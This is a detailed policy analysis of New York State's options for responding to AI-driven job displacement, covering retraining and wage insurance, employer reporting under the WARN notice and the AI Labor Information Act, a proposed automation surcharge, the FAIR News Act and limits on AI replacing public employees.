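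Project QUEST, in San Antonio, is closer to what Hochul has in mind. It pays for low-income adults, most of them women, to train at community colleges, largely for health care jobs such as nursing. Anne Roder and Mark Elliott followed 410 applicants and found that in the ninth year, those who won a place earned about $5,000 more than those who did not. In the early years participants earned no more than the others, since many were still studying. The program cost a little over $10,000 a person.

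These programs test applicants' reading and math, interview them about their motivation and turn many away. Most also serve people on low wages, who have more to gain. A 55-year-old executive assistant earning $60,000 would not have qualified for many of them, and nobody knows whether she would see the same benefit.

Broader programs have done worse. In a federal experiment covering 28 areas and more than 34,000 job seekers, the research company Mathematica compared people who could get money for training with people who could get only help from a career counselor. After 30 months, the offer of training money had not raised earnings, partly because many people in the other group found training elsewhere. Help from a counselor raised earnings and costs much less than training.

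The best evidence on experienced workers comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program that offered training and extended unemployment benefits to people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose cases went, largely by chance, to lenient government investigators with those whose cases went to strict ones. Workers who got into the program gave up about $10,000 in pay while they trained but earned roughly $50,000 more over ten years. Their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of that period.

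So retraining can work, even for mid-career workers, but New York would have to build it around particular employers and accept that some people will not benefit. Training 7,100 people a year at $5,000 to $10,500 each, roughly the range of the cheaper programs above, would cost the state between $35 million and $75 million. Finding enough good providers would be harder than finding the money. Project QUEST's results come from a few hundred people in one city, and successful programs often get worse as they grow.

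### Wage insurance

Some office workers will not want to go back to school, and for them a new job at lower pay may be the realistic choice. Wage insurance covers part of the lost pay for a limited time, which makes it easier to accept such a job quickly.

Trade Adjustment Assistance included a form of wage insurance. It paid workers aged 50 or over half the gap between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years, if the new job paid no more than $50,000. In 2024, Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just over and just under 50. Those eligible for the insurance found work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The researchers estimated that the program paid for itself, because people who worked sooner paid more tax and drew less in benefits.

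An earlier Canadian trial was less encouraging. In the 1990s, researchers offered laid-off workers three quarters of their lost pay for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. The offer raised the share who found one in time by only about four percentage points, and made little lasting difference to workers' earnings. The American workers were older and had lost jobs in declining industries, so they may have had more reason to take whatever job was available. Many secretaries in their fifties are in a similar position.

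New York could not simply copy the federal rules. Trade Adjustment Assistance required officials to establish that foreign trade had contributed to a job loss, which was slow even when a whole factory had closed. Proving that AI had eliminated one bookkeeper's job would be much harder, and her employer might have no reason to help. The state could avoid having to prove the cause by covering older workers who lose an office job for any reason, but this would cost more. The federal program stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, when Congress let it lapse, so New York would have to pay for its own program.

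Wage insurance also would not help the young people who make up most of the measured shortfall, because they have no previous wage to insure. They need employers to offer them a first job. Paid apprenticeships or a subsidy for hiring beginners would meet that need more directly than the training Hochul described in August.

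## Requiring employers to report what AI does to jobs

State officials have tried three ways to find out from employers where AI is replacing workers. Since March 2025 the Department of Labor has asked about automation whenever a company gives notice of a large layoff. In February 2026 the state comptroller wrote to 100 companies in which the state pension fund owns shares. In June 2026 the legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act, which would make most large and medium-sized employers report every year.

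### The question on layoff notices

A New York employer planning a large layoff must usually notify the Department of Labor 90 days ahead. This WARN notice, named after the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, gives the state time to offer help before the jobs end. In January 2025, Governor Hochul announced that the notices would also cover AI, which no other state had tried. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) warned the same week that employers might be reluctant to admit that AI had caused layoffs.

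The department added the question two months later. An employer marks a checkbox if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and then names the technology, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026).

None of the notices that employers sent the state in the first year cited AI, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* By early 2026 the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers. None had cited AI by May either. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) repeated the first-year finding on 3 December but gave no count for the months since.

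Almost any other evidence would predict a number higher than zero. Employers across the country blamed AI for about 55,000 job cuts in 2025, almost 5% of the total. At that rate, employers would have attributed roughly 1,400 of the job losses in the New York notices to AI. Workers blame AI less often. In Gallup polling published in June 2026, 1% of people who had lost a job gave AI as the main reason. That share would still be about 280 of the New Yorkers covered by the notices.

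One explanation is that employers don't know what the question means. Hochul had the department change its form, but the legislature did not change the WARN statute. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) describes the checkbox as mandatory, while National Law Review notes that employers may wonder whether they have to answer. They may also be unsure which software counts as automation, and whether automation has to be the only cause of the layoffs. The reasons employers did give include economic conditions, a lost contract, bankruptcy, a sale and relocation. A company that is short of money and uses AI to manage with fewer people could honestly cite economic conditions.

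Employers also have little to gain from marking the box. The state publishes WARN notices, so a company that blamed AI could expect headlines and angry employees. If it left the box blank, officials would struggle to prove that it should have marked it. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox."

Employers also don't have to file the form for many job losses. Layoffs generally require a notice only if at least 25 full-time employees lose their jobs within 30 days and make up a third of the staff at that site, or if at least 250 do. The office jobs that Molly Kinder expects to disappear one or two at a time would fall far below those thresholds.

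Other states have since put the question into law. California's law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, takes effect in July 2027. It requires employers to tell workers if AI is responsible for a mass layoff, and the state to publish a quarterly summary of such job losses. Connecticut's rules took effect in October 2026. If companies in those states start citing AI, the weak legal basis of New York's question was probably a large part of the problem; otherwise, a stricter form is unlikely to help New York much.

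### The comptroller's letter

Comptroller Tom DiNapoli approached companies as an investor. He is the sole trustee of the state pension fund, which had about $273 billion in April 2026. In late February his office wrote to 100 companies the fund invests in, including Apple, Alphabet, Walmart, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. According to City & State, the letter requested:

- data on jobs that each company had created, eliminated or restructured because of AI
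- the parts of the business that AI had affected most
- what the company was spending or doing to help its workforce adapt
- its policies for overseeing AI.

DiNapoli wrote that he was particularly worried about people early in their careers, in professions where AI might replace judgment that beginners used to learn on the job.

About a month later, his office said it had begun to receive some responses. Visa, Morgan Stanley, IBM and Verizon were among the companies that had asked for meetings. A meeting can be useful to an investor, but it also lets a company discuss its plans without putting a number in writing. None of the reports on the letter names a company that supplied the job figures.

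In April, DiNapoli pressed Amazon, Salesforce, Meta and Pinterest for more detail about job cuts they had attributed to AI and about what they expected next, according to *NY Common joins allocator push on company AI transparency* (2026). He said companies advertised AI's productivity gains, but their disclosures about workers were inconsistent and incomplete, as *DiNapoli calls for corporate transparency on AI-driven job losses* (2026) reports.

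Two company announcements from 2026 show what he meant. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, told shareholders that AI was the reason he was cutting staff from about 10,000 to fewer than 6,000. The software company Oracle reported in June that its workforce had shrunk by roughly 21,000 over the year, and separately that its use of AI had led to reductions. An investor can roughly estimate AI's effect at Block, but can't tell from Oracle's two statements whether AI accounted for 1,000 of the lost jobs or 20,000.

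If a company refuses to answer, DiNapoli can ask its other shareholders to vote for disclosure. The fund filed 28 shareholder proposals in 2025, three of them about AI transparency. Such proposals usually lose, and companies can often ignore the ones that pass. Morningstar Sustainalytics, a research firm, found that 15 AI-related proposals averaged 30% support, compared with 16% for proposals on other social and environmental subjects. Two of the largest American fund managers, Vanguard and State Street, supported none of the AI proposals they voted on.

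Even full answers would have helped the state only a little. The state could not have told from a global company's total how many of the jobs were in Rochester. The pension fund's biggest holdings also do not include the private insurers, law firms and clinics that employ many of New York's office workers, and the state would need a law to get answers from those employers.

### What the AI Labor Information Act requires

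Harry Bronson, a Rochester Democrat who chairs the Assembly's Labor Committee, co-chaired a hearing on AI and work in December 2025. *Assembly hearing addresses how AI is affecting New York's workforce* (Crichton, 2025) quotes him as saying that some studies pointed to higher productivity and new opportunities while others raised "serious concerns" about lost jobs. Three weeks later Senator Michelle Hinchey, a Democrat from Kingston, introduced a bill to collect information on AI's effects on jobs, and Bronson sponsored it in the Assembly. Hinchey had earlier proposed taxing companies that replaced workers with AI, but she dropped the tax.

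Hinchey widened the reporting bill twice as it moved through the Senate. According to the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8706B* (2026), the January version covered businesses "resident in" New York with more than 100 employees. The second version covered any business of that size "doing business in" the state, and the third lowered the threshold to more than 50 employees. All three also covered publicly traded companies of any size.

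The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) contains the final text. By 1 March each year, every covered business would have to report on the previous calendar year. It would give three estimates:

- how many employees AI had displaced, or whose hours had fallen because of it
- how many employees it had hired, or whose hours had risen, because of AI
- how many previously filled positions it had decided not to fill because of AI.

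In each case, AI need only be part of the reason. The business would also have to describe:

- its objectives in using AI
- any human oversight of the AI
- how often and for how long it used AI
- any use of AI with sensitive personal data, including how it stored the data and controlled access
- its other measures for oversight and reducing risk.

The bill defines "covered business" but not "artificial intelligence" or "displaced". A cautious employer might therefore report on its spam filter, while another might count only chatbots. It is also unclear whether a clerk who is moved to a different job at the same company because of AI counts as displaced.

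The 50 employees don't have to work in New York either. Read literally, the bill would cover a Texas company with 60 employees, one of them a saleswoman in Buffalo, and it doesn't specify whether the company should report on her alone or on all 60. Bloomberg Law's *New York Moves Toward Mandate on Disclosing AI Impact in Hiring* (2026) describes the bill as applying to companies "based in New York", which is closer to the January version.

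The bill tells the Department of Labor to design a standard form, which could clear up much of this. The form might separate New York staff from others and give examples of what to count, since a vague form would repeat the trouble with the WARN checkbox on a larger scale. The department could also require more information about how AI affects hiring and business.

The department would then have 120 days from the 1 March deadline, until 29 June, to publish its own report, with totals and an analysis by industry, region and size of business. The legislature normally finishes its session in early June, so lawmakers would usually have to wait until the following January to act on the findings. By then, the findings would describe AI use between 12 and 24 months earlier. They would also come too late for the FutureWorks Commission, which must finish by the end of 2026.

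A business that did not report could face a penalty of up to $500 a day. If it corrected the failure to the labor commissioner's satisfaction within 90 days of the department's notice, she would have to reduce or waive the penalty. The bill gives the department no specific power to audit the estimates and sets no separate penalty for careless or dishonest ones.

### How an insurer might fill in the report

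Consider an invented insurance company in Syracuse with 200 full-time employees, all in one office. Forty of them process claims, at a rate of about 2,000 claims a year each. In April 2027 the company adopts an AI tool that reads each claim and drafts a decision. Four claims processors retire or resign during the year and the company doesn't replace them. It cuts six others from five days a week to four, and hires two people to run the tool and check its work. Its report, due on 1 March 2028, might look like this:

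| What the insurer must report | Its entry |
|---|---|
| Employees displaced, or with fewer hours | 6 |
| Employees hired, or with more hours | 2 |
| Positions left unfilled | 4 |
| Objectives | Settle claims faster and at lower cost |
| Human oversight | A claims processor approves every decision |
| Frequency and length of use | Every working day since April 2027 |
| Sensitive personal data | The tool reads medical records, which the company encrypts and only claims staff can open |
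| Other safeguards | Supervisors recheck a sample of claims every month |

The company would not have to give a WARN notice, because it dismissed nobody and cut hours for only six people, well below the minimum of 25. It could even lay off 60 people at once, spread across departments, without meeting the mass-layoff threshold, which for this company is a third of its staff, or about 66 people. Through the annual report, the state would learn of changes that it now has no way of seeing.

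The figures may be less precise than they look. If the insurer also lost a large customer that year, and its claims fell from 80,000 to 76,000, it would have needed only 38 claims processors at the old rate of work, even without AI. It might then have left two of the four positions empty anyway.

It is unclear whether the company should report four unfilled positions or two. If the tool contributed to the decision on each vacancy, the phrase "in full or in part" suggests four. But a manager who thinks the lost customer explains two of the vacancies could defend reporting two. The state could not easily tell which method a company had used, and adding up thousands of such answers would not remove the inconsistency.

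The totals would also be hard to interpret. After the changes, the insurer has 36 claims processors, six of them working four days a week, the equivalent of 34.8 full-time workers. It would have needed 38 without the tool, so AI has removed the work of 3.2 full-time jobs, or 1.2 after counting the two new hires. Yet the first three lines of the report would show ten jobs or workers affected for the worse and two for the better.

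The combined figure in the first line makes this worse, because six people who each lose one day of work a week would count the same as six people who lose their jobs, unless the department's form separated the two groups.

Even the estimate of 38 depends on a guess about what managers would have done without AI. They might have frozen hiring after losing the customer, or used the quieter months to clear a backlog. Without the savings from AI, the company might have raised its prices and lost more business. Economists can at least compare similar companies and workers, but an employer can't make that comparison using only its own records.

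### Why the sponsors and unions want it

Hinchey mainly argues that the state is planning without basic facts. Whittaker reports in *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* that she told the Senate companies were laying off thousands of people at a time, and that New York did not know how large the effect would be or what its unemployment system would need. She also wanted to know whether companies were dismissing people or hiring fewer, which the bill's separate line for unfilled positions would help show.

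The bill's greatest advantage over existing layoff notices, known as WARN notices, is that it covers unfilled positions. This matters because so far AI seems to have reduced hiring more than it has caused layoffs. The bill would still miss some of the effect because it covers only positions that someone previously held. A growing company that used AI to avoid creating 20 new jobs would not have to report them as unfilled.

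On 27 August 2026, Hinchey and Bronson joined union leaders in Rochester to urge Hochul to sign the bill. Their announcement, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists the AFL-CIO, the Communications Workers of America and the Teamsters as supporters. The coalition wants the state to use the yearly figures to decide where to offer training and which industries to help. For example, if insurers around Syracuse reported leaving claims jobs unfilled, a local college could stop preparing students for them.

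Under the bill, an employer could report replacing half its staff and face no consequence. Hinchey's description of the bill as "a starting point" is therefore more accurate than that of Dan Maloney, who leads the Rochester area's labor federation and called it a "break wall against the AI tsunami." Unions could use the reported figures to argue for stronger laws, which is probably part of why the bill appeals to them and worries employers.

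But at least one business group, Upstate United, supports the bill, and its executive director said that gathering information before writing broader rules is a thoughtful approach, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

### What employers and other critics say

The Business Council of New York State, which has more than 3,200 members, asked lawmakers to reject the bill. Its paper *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)* argues that companies cannot separate AI's effect from ordinary restructuring or market changes. Senator George Borrello, a Republican from western New York, raised the same problem in the Senate debate, asking whether using ChatGPT for his advertising instead of hiring someone would count.

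In Borrello's example, the bill's wording would require him to report one unfilled position if a marketing employee had left and he used ChatGPT instead of hiring a replacement, but nothing if he had never employed anyone to do the work. That distinction would seem arbitrary to a business owner, and the effect on people looking for marketing work is much the same in both cases.

Two policy researchers made a broader version of this criticism in National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that generally favors technology companies, said most AI tools make workers more productive rather than directly replacing them. He expects inconsistent data because the bill doesn't distinguish between the two effects. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law,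 warned that lawmakers could draw false conclusions from the totals.

The three estimates would be rough. The Syracuse example suggests that two honest employers in the same position could give answers that differ by a factor of two. Rough figures could still give some indication of a trend if each employer used the same method every year, but companies' willingness to blame AI can change quickly. Nationally, employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, compared with 54,694 in the same period of 2025, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, reported by Giella. Some of that increase probably reflects more displacement, and some may reflect executives blaming AI because it is more flattering than admitting to weak sales.

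The state could avoid much of the problem by relying less on employers' opinions about causes. Almost every employer already files quarterly wage records for unemployment insurance. If the Department of Labor matched those records with the reports on how companies use AI, it could compare hiring at claims offices that had adopted AI with hiring at similar offices that had not. The Danish researchers used a similar method. The comparison would be imperfect, since companies that adopt AI early differ from others in many ways, but employers would not have to guess how many people they would have employed without AI. The bill's descriptive questions, which drew less attention in the debate, may therefore be more useful than its job estimates.

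#### Would a survey be enough?

Borrello also said the Department of Labor could simply survey employers to learn about AI's effect on jobs. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York already surveys employers in the region. Its September 2025 results showed few layoffs because of AI, but some companies were hiring less because of it and others were hiring people who knew how to use it, according to the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics.

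There is a good case for his suggestion, because a survey costs less and companies may be more candid when nobody will publish their names. About 1% of service companies in the Federal Reserve's survey reported AI layoffs, while none of the 162 employers filing WARN notices marked the box. This is only weak evidence that confidentiality matters, because the two groups differ and, at a 1% rate, fewer than two of the 162 employers would have marked it.

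However, a voluntary survey would have trouble producing detailed results. To learn anything useful about clerical work in Syracuse, the state would need answers from many employers there, and those cutting the most jobs might be the least willing to respond. A sensible compromise would be a confidential survey that a random sample of employers had to answer. Reluctant employers in the sample could not opt out, and the survey would burden far fewer businesses than the bill as passed, which would require every covered business to report every year.

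Frazier proposed a different substitute, in which New York would work with AI companies to get faster information on how people use their systems. These companies can see within days when customers give their systems more bookkeeping tasks. They generally cannot see whether a bookkeeper lost her job as a result, so their data would complement employers' reports but could not replace them.

#### Costs, penalties and trade secrets

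Borrello called the bill "very onerous", mainly because of the $500 daily penalty. Companies would have 90 days to fix a missing report, so few that meant to comply would pay it. For most, the larger burden would be staff time. A 60-person company might have no human resources department, and its employees may use AI tools that the owner doesn't know about. Reporting how often and for how long employees use AI could take more work than estimating the three job figures. The original threshold of 100 employees would have exempted many of these companies, but it would also have provided less information about small offices.

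The Business Council's complaint about the department's power to add requirements is partly justified, because the department could lengthen the form each year without a vote of the legislature. But any additions must concern AI's effects on hiring and business, so the power is not quite the "blank check" the council calls it. The council also objects to the phrase "increased use" of AI, but the final bill refers only to "use", which broadens the duty because a company would have to consider the effects of all its AI, not only what it had recently added.

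The council's concern about trade secrets is serious. The state's annual report would contain only totals, but the bill has no provision to keep each company's report confidential. New York's Freedom of Information Law allows agencies to withhold records whose disclosure would substantially harm a company's competitive position. That exemption might cover a description of an insurer's software, but it is less clear that it would cover the number of jobs the insurer left empty. A company that expected reporters to request its figures would have the same reason to understate them as it has to leave the WARN checkbox blank. A confidentiality clause would address employers' fair complaint and probably improve the data.

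Finally, the council predicted that federal law would soon replace any state requirement. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2025 to make companies report AI-related layoffs to the federal Department of Labor, and House members introduced a version in June 2026. Congress had passed neither by early December. New York would risk some duplicated work by acting now, but if it waited, it might go several more years without figures.

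### Awaiting Hochul's decision

The Assembly passed the bill 105 to 35 in early June 2026, and the Senate then passed it 38 to 22 on 4 June. The Assembly's majority was large enough to override a veto, but the Senate's was four votes short.

As of 6 December 2026, Hochul had not announced signing or vetoing the bill. National Law Review reported in July that she had taken no public position, and the last report explicitly saying she had not acted dates from 4 September. Clark did not include the bill among the notable signings and vetoes from Hochul's November batch. In a 3 December account of state rules on AI layoffs, Giella mentioned New York's WARN question but no new reporting law, which suggests that Hochul had not signed the bill by then. She has until the end of the year to decide.

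The sponsors have argued that this timetable is too slow for AI. It also creates a practical problem for their bill, which would take effect immediately. If Hochul signed it on 31 December, the first reports would be due 60 days later. They would cover a year in which no employer had a duty to keep track, and the department would have to design the form in the same 60 days, so the reports would be mostly guesswork. A chapter amendment could solve this by moving the first deadline to March 2028.

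Hochul has reasons to sign the bill. She ordered the WARN question, and after it had produced nothing for a year, she asked the FutureWorks Commission for better ways to monitor AI's effect on employment. Vetoing the bill would be awkward unless the commission had a better proposal. But *New York Senate Passes Bill Mandating Annual AI Workforce Impact Report*, from the CHRO Association, which represents human resources executives, calls the bill the most expansive requirement of its kind in the country and notes that she has vetoed other substantial AI bills under pressure from business. She could also veto it on the ground that the commission should report first.

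Hochul seems somewhat more likely to sign the bill with substantial amendments than to veto it. She could ask for a higher threshold, clear definitions, confidential reports and a later start while keeping the basic duty to report. If she vetoes it, Hinchey and Bronson would have to reintroduce it in January, and the earliest reports would probably slip to 2028.

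## Limiting or taxing the replacement of workers

Harry Bronson, the Assembly sponsor of the AI Labor Information Act, also has a bill that would go beyond reporting and tax companies for displacing workers. The FAIR News Act originally would have banned replacing newsroom staff with AI, but its sponsors removed the ban before both houses passed the bill in June 2026. So far the state has adopted a limit on replacing workers with AI only for its own employees.

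### The Workforce Stabilization Act

Bronson introduced this bill in February 2025 and later amended it. As amended, the New York State Assembly's *New York workforce stabilization act* (2025) would require a business with more than 100 employees to write an impact assessment before using any AI. The business would have to send the assessment to the Department of Labor at least 30 days before first using the AI, and write a new one every two years and before any material change to the system.

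The assessment would explain the AI's purpose, how well it was likely to work, which algorithms and training data it used, and how it used personal data. The employer would also estimate how many employees AI had already displaced and how many more it would displace. That forecast is the assessment's main advantage over the reporting bill, which covers only the previous year.

But the bill has no exemption for minor tools. A company that wanted an AI note-taker for its video calls would have to wait a month and describe training data that the software's maker probably keeps secret.

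Business groups raised similar problems on 15 January 2026, when Senator Kristen Gonzalez held a hearing on her New York AI Act, a separate bill about AI in high-stakes decisions such as hiring. According to the New York State Senate's *Hearing Report* (2026), Chris Gilrein of TechNet, a technology industry group, complained that the bill required new reports after any "substantial change" without making clear what that meant. Bronson's phrase "material change" is hardly clearer. Alex Alonso of the Society for Human Resource Management said vague wording in a New York City law on hiring software had led some employers to do more than it required and others to delay using the software.

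Yet Meghan Pensyl of the Business Software Alliance favored impact assessments run by the companies themselves over outside audits. This suggests that industry might accept a narrower version of Bronson's idea, though she might object to filing the assessments with the state. Senator John Liu asked why the industry objected to transparency at all and, according to the report, got no direct answer.

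Mia McDonald of the Communications Workers of America told the same hearing that her union had begun sending employers formal requests for information about how they were using AI. Unions would still need to make these requests under Bronson's bill, because employers would send their assessments to the department and would not have to show them to staff.

#### How the surcharge would work

A corporation would owe a surcharge if it used AI or other automation to replace enough people, either by dismissing them or by substantially cutting their hours. The threshold depends on the size of the company:

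| Employees | Displaced employees needed to trigger the surcharge |
|---|---|
| 100 to 250 | 25 |
| 251 to 500 | 50 |
| 501 to 1,000 | 100 |
| 1,001 or more | 250 |

The surcharge is 2% of the corporation's "business income base", roughly the part of its profit that New York taxes. The state's ordinary rate on that income is 6.5%, or 7.25% for companies with more than $5 million of it, so the surcharge would raise a company's state income tax by 28% to 31%.

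The amount of tax depends on a company's profit, not on how many people lose their jobs. A large company with $1 billion of New York income would owe $20 million whether it displaced 250 people or 5,000. That is $80,000 a job in the first case and $4,000 in the second, so once a company had crossed the threshold, the tax would give it no reason to stop displacing workers. A company that made no profit would owe nothing. Most large law firms would probably owe nothing either, because they are partnerships.

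The bill contains a second 2% surcharge, which has attracted less notice. It would apply to any corporation that uses AI for "data mining", which the bill defines broadly enough to include searching a single electronic database. The corporation would owe the surcharge whatever its size and even if it had displaced no one. Read literally, the bill would require an incorporated family hardware store to pay the surcharge for using AI to search its sales records.

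The tax commissioner could waive the displacement surcharge for companies facing a labor shortage, for those that need automation to produce farm goods, and for small businesses that need it to survive. The small-business waiver would cover almost no companies, because state law defines a small business as one with 100 employees or fewer, and the surcharge starts at 100. Revenue from both surcharges would go to retraining, other workforce programs or the unemployment insurance fund.

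The bill has made little progress. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A5429A* traces it to a proposal from the 2023–24 session and shows that Bronson's first version applied to companies of any size that displaced more than 15 employees. BillTrack50's *NY A05429* lists its last action as a return to the Assembly's Labor Committee on 7 January 2026. Bronson chairs that committee, so opposition from the chair does not explain the delay. Like other unfinished bills, it is due to lapse on 31 December 2026.

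### Arguments over a tax on automation

Supporters of such a tax argue that employers pay tax on workers but not on the software that replaces them, which is only partly true in New York. An employer owes about $3,960 in Social Security and Medicare taxes on the median office worker's pay of $51,771. If it spent the same amount on software subscriptions in Syracuse, it would often owe 8% sales tax, or about $4,140.

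Most of the difference comes from taxes on the worker, who pays another $3,960 for Social Security and Medicare, plus income tax. Those taxes also affect the employer, because they raise the salary it has to offer for someone to take home a given amount.

Supporters also argue that the public pays much of the cost when a company replaces its staff. A laid-off clerk on that salary could claim unemployment benefits of about $500 a week for 26 weeks, or roughly $13,000. The state already recovers some of this by charging higher unemployment insurance rates to employers whose former workers claim more. But the state does not charge employers for the income tax it loses, any Medicaid the clerk needs, or the lower pay she may have to accept in her next job.

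The main argument against a tax is that automation makes companies more productive, which can lower prices and sometimes create jobs. Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo found that French manufacturers that bought robots added jobs while their competitors cut them, and that total employment in their industries fell. A national tax might reduce that loss, but a New York tax could leave local companies among the competitors that cut jobs.

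Automation is also hard to define. Bronson's bill counts any system that uses algorithms to "automate, support, or replace human labor", which would include a spreadsheet. The state would then have to decide whether such a system caused a layoff. Employers already struggle to answer that question on layoff notices, even when no tax depends on it.

Leaving the state might not reduce a company's surcharge, because New York taxes a corporation's profit according to where its customers are. An insurer's software supplier could move its whole staff to New Jersey and still owe about the same amount. But the surcharge applies to replacing people with machines, not to moving their jobs. A company would owe nothing for moving 300 clerical jobs from Albany to Florida but could owe millions for automating them in Albany. The surcharge could therefore encourage companies to move the kind of jobs the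 bill is supposed to protect.

### What economists have calculated

Economists who have calculated a tax rate for automation mostly favor a low one. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning calculated a rate of between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. They used estimates of how much industrial robots had lowered American wages, and assumed that the government cares about inequality but cannot send money directly to the people robots hurt. If it could, it would have no reason to tax the robots. In their model, the best rate may fall as automation spreads.

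João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles reached a related conclusion in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022). In their model, young people can choose a career that robots don't threaten, but people already in routine jobs are stuck there. A robot tax is worthwhile until those workers retire, after which the best rate is zero. This argument fits New York's older secretaries well, but it is a weaker case for helping the young people who seem to have lost the most from AI so far, because many of them can still change careers.

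Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo make a stronger case in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020). They estimate that the United States taxed labor at an effective rate of at least 25%, but taxed software and equipment at about 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. They argue that this gap leads companies to install machines that are barely better than the people they replace. They would prefer to cut the tax on labor to about 18% and raise the tax on capital to about 27%, which increases employment by 4% in their model. If the government cannot do that, they suggest a tax of about 10% on automation, which increases employment in the model by little more than 1%.

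These estimates are of limited use to New York. They all assume that a national government sets the taxes, and the state cannot cut federal payroll taxes. They also rely on evidence from before modern AI systems, much of it about factory robots, which are expensive and do a narrow range of tasks. Nobody knows whether AI that can do most office work would justify a higher rate. The estimates are also for taxes on the machines, whereas Bronson would tax the profits of companies that use them.

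### One company's choice

A hypothetical medical billing company in Buffalo has 400 employees and $8 million a year of New York income. For $2.9 million a year, it can buy an AI system that does the work of 52 clerks, each of whom costs $65,000 in pay, benefits and payroll taxes. The company would owe the displacement surcharge if it dismissed 50 or more.

It could also dismiss 49 and wait for the other three to retire or find new jobs. If that took an average of six months, it would spend $97,500 on their pay in the meantime. Ignoring severance and other taxes, its first-year gain would be:

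| Choice | Gain before surcharge | Surcharge | Gain after surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all the clerks | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Dismiss 52 | $480,000 | $169,600 | $310,400 |
| Dismiss 49 and wait for three to leave | $382,500 | $0 | $382,500 |

The company would dismiss all 52 clerks without the surcharge, but would do better to dismiss only 49 if it applied. The surcharge would keep the other three in work for about six months longer, and the state would collect nothing for retraining.

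The surcharge would matter more if the system saved less money. If the system cost $3.25 million, dismissing 52 clerks would save the company $130,000 but incur a surcharge of $162,600, so the company would not do it. It would still make a net gain of $32,500 by dismissing 49.

A tax on the software itself would be harder to avoid. At the 10% rate that Acemoglu and his colleagues suggest, the company would owe $290,000 on the cheaper system and would still buy it. It would owe $325,000 on the more expensive one, which is more than that system saves, so it would keep all 52 clerks. At Costinot and Werning's highest rate, it would buy either system. A flat tax on AI spending would therefore mostly prevent the automation that adds least to productivity, but it would also fall on tools that help employees without replacing any of them.

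### The FAIR News Act

Senator Patricia Fahy, an Albany Democrat, took a more direct approach with the bill she introduced in July 2025. The first version, published by the New York State Senate, prohibited news organizations from using generative AI in ways that led to dismissals or shorter hours. It also barred them from transferring existing duties to AI. This might have prevented a newspaper from giving transcription software to reporters who typed up their own interviews.

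That version would also have required news organizations to tell staff how they were using AI, have a human review AI content before publication, and get journalists' consent before training AI on their work. An amended version from the New York State Senate dropped all these rules and the ban on displacement.

The final text of the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) keeps only a duty to label. News content "substantially" created by generative AI must carry a notice at the top, or a spoken one at the start of a recording. The attorney general could ask a court to stop violations and impose penalties of $1,000 for the first and $5,000 for each later one.

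Only the bill's statement of purpose still mentions protecting newsroom staff from automation, although City & State reported that the bill would protect them. A publisher could dismiss its entire sports desk, have AI write the match reports and comply by labeling them. The label may make this less attractive if readers distrust AI news, which is presumably one reason unions still support the bill. The NewsGuild of New York (2026), which represents journalists, called the bill "an important first step".

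Even the duty to label has a large exception for anything eligible for copyright. American copyright protects only human authorship, so a match report written by AI would need a label if nobody edited it, but might not if an editor rewrote much of it. *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, objects that editors would have to settle an uncertain point of copyright law for every article. It expects small newsrooms to label everything or stop using AI, since they can't afford lawyers to check.

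The more serious objection concerns freedom of the press. In 1974 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized, partly because it interfered with editors' decisions. New York already requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers, but Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press points out that advertising has weaker constitutional protection than editorial work, according to Ethics and Journalism's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists*.

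The FAIR News Act passed the Senate 53 to 7 and the Assembly 130 to 1 (Whittaker, 2026, *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature*). It was still awaiting Hochul's decision on 1 October, and she had announced none by 6 December. In November, she vetoed the bill on AI accuracy warnings partly because of free-speech concerns, Campbell reported. Those concerns apply more strongly to a law aimed at the press, so the FAIR News Act seems more likely to be vetoed or substantially amended than to take effect as written.

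### The state's own use of AI

New York has more freedom to limit the replacement of public employees, because it is their employer. In December 2024 Hochul signed the LOADinG Act, which regulated state agencies' use of automated decision-making systems and barred agencies from using them to dismiss employees, cut their hours or take over their existing duties. A 2025 chapter amendment weakened the act's oversight rules but kept the protection for workers.

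A year later she signed S.7599, which requires public bodies, from police forces to school districts, to disclose details of their AI use, according to Bloomberg Government. Disclosure is easier to enforce for public bodies than for private companies, because public bodies have no competitors to hide their software from and already have to answer requests for their records.

At the January hearing, Odetty Tineo of DC 37, a union with 150,000 members in New York City, asked legislators to extend the LOADinG Act's approach to private employers. She also wanted employers to negotiate with unions before using AI in high-risk ways. Tineo said the city had about 1,500 vacancies in clerical jobs handling food assistance and Medicaid, and was in no hurry to fill them because it expected AI to do the work eventually. A ban on displacing workers might not cover these vacancies, because no current worker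 would lose a job.

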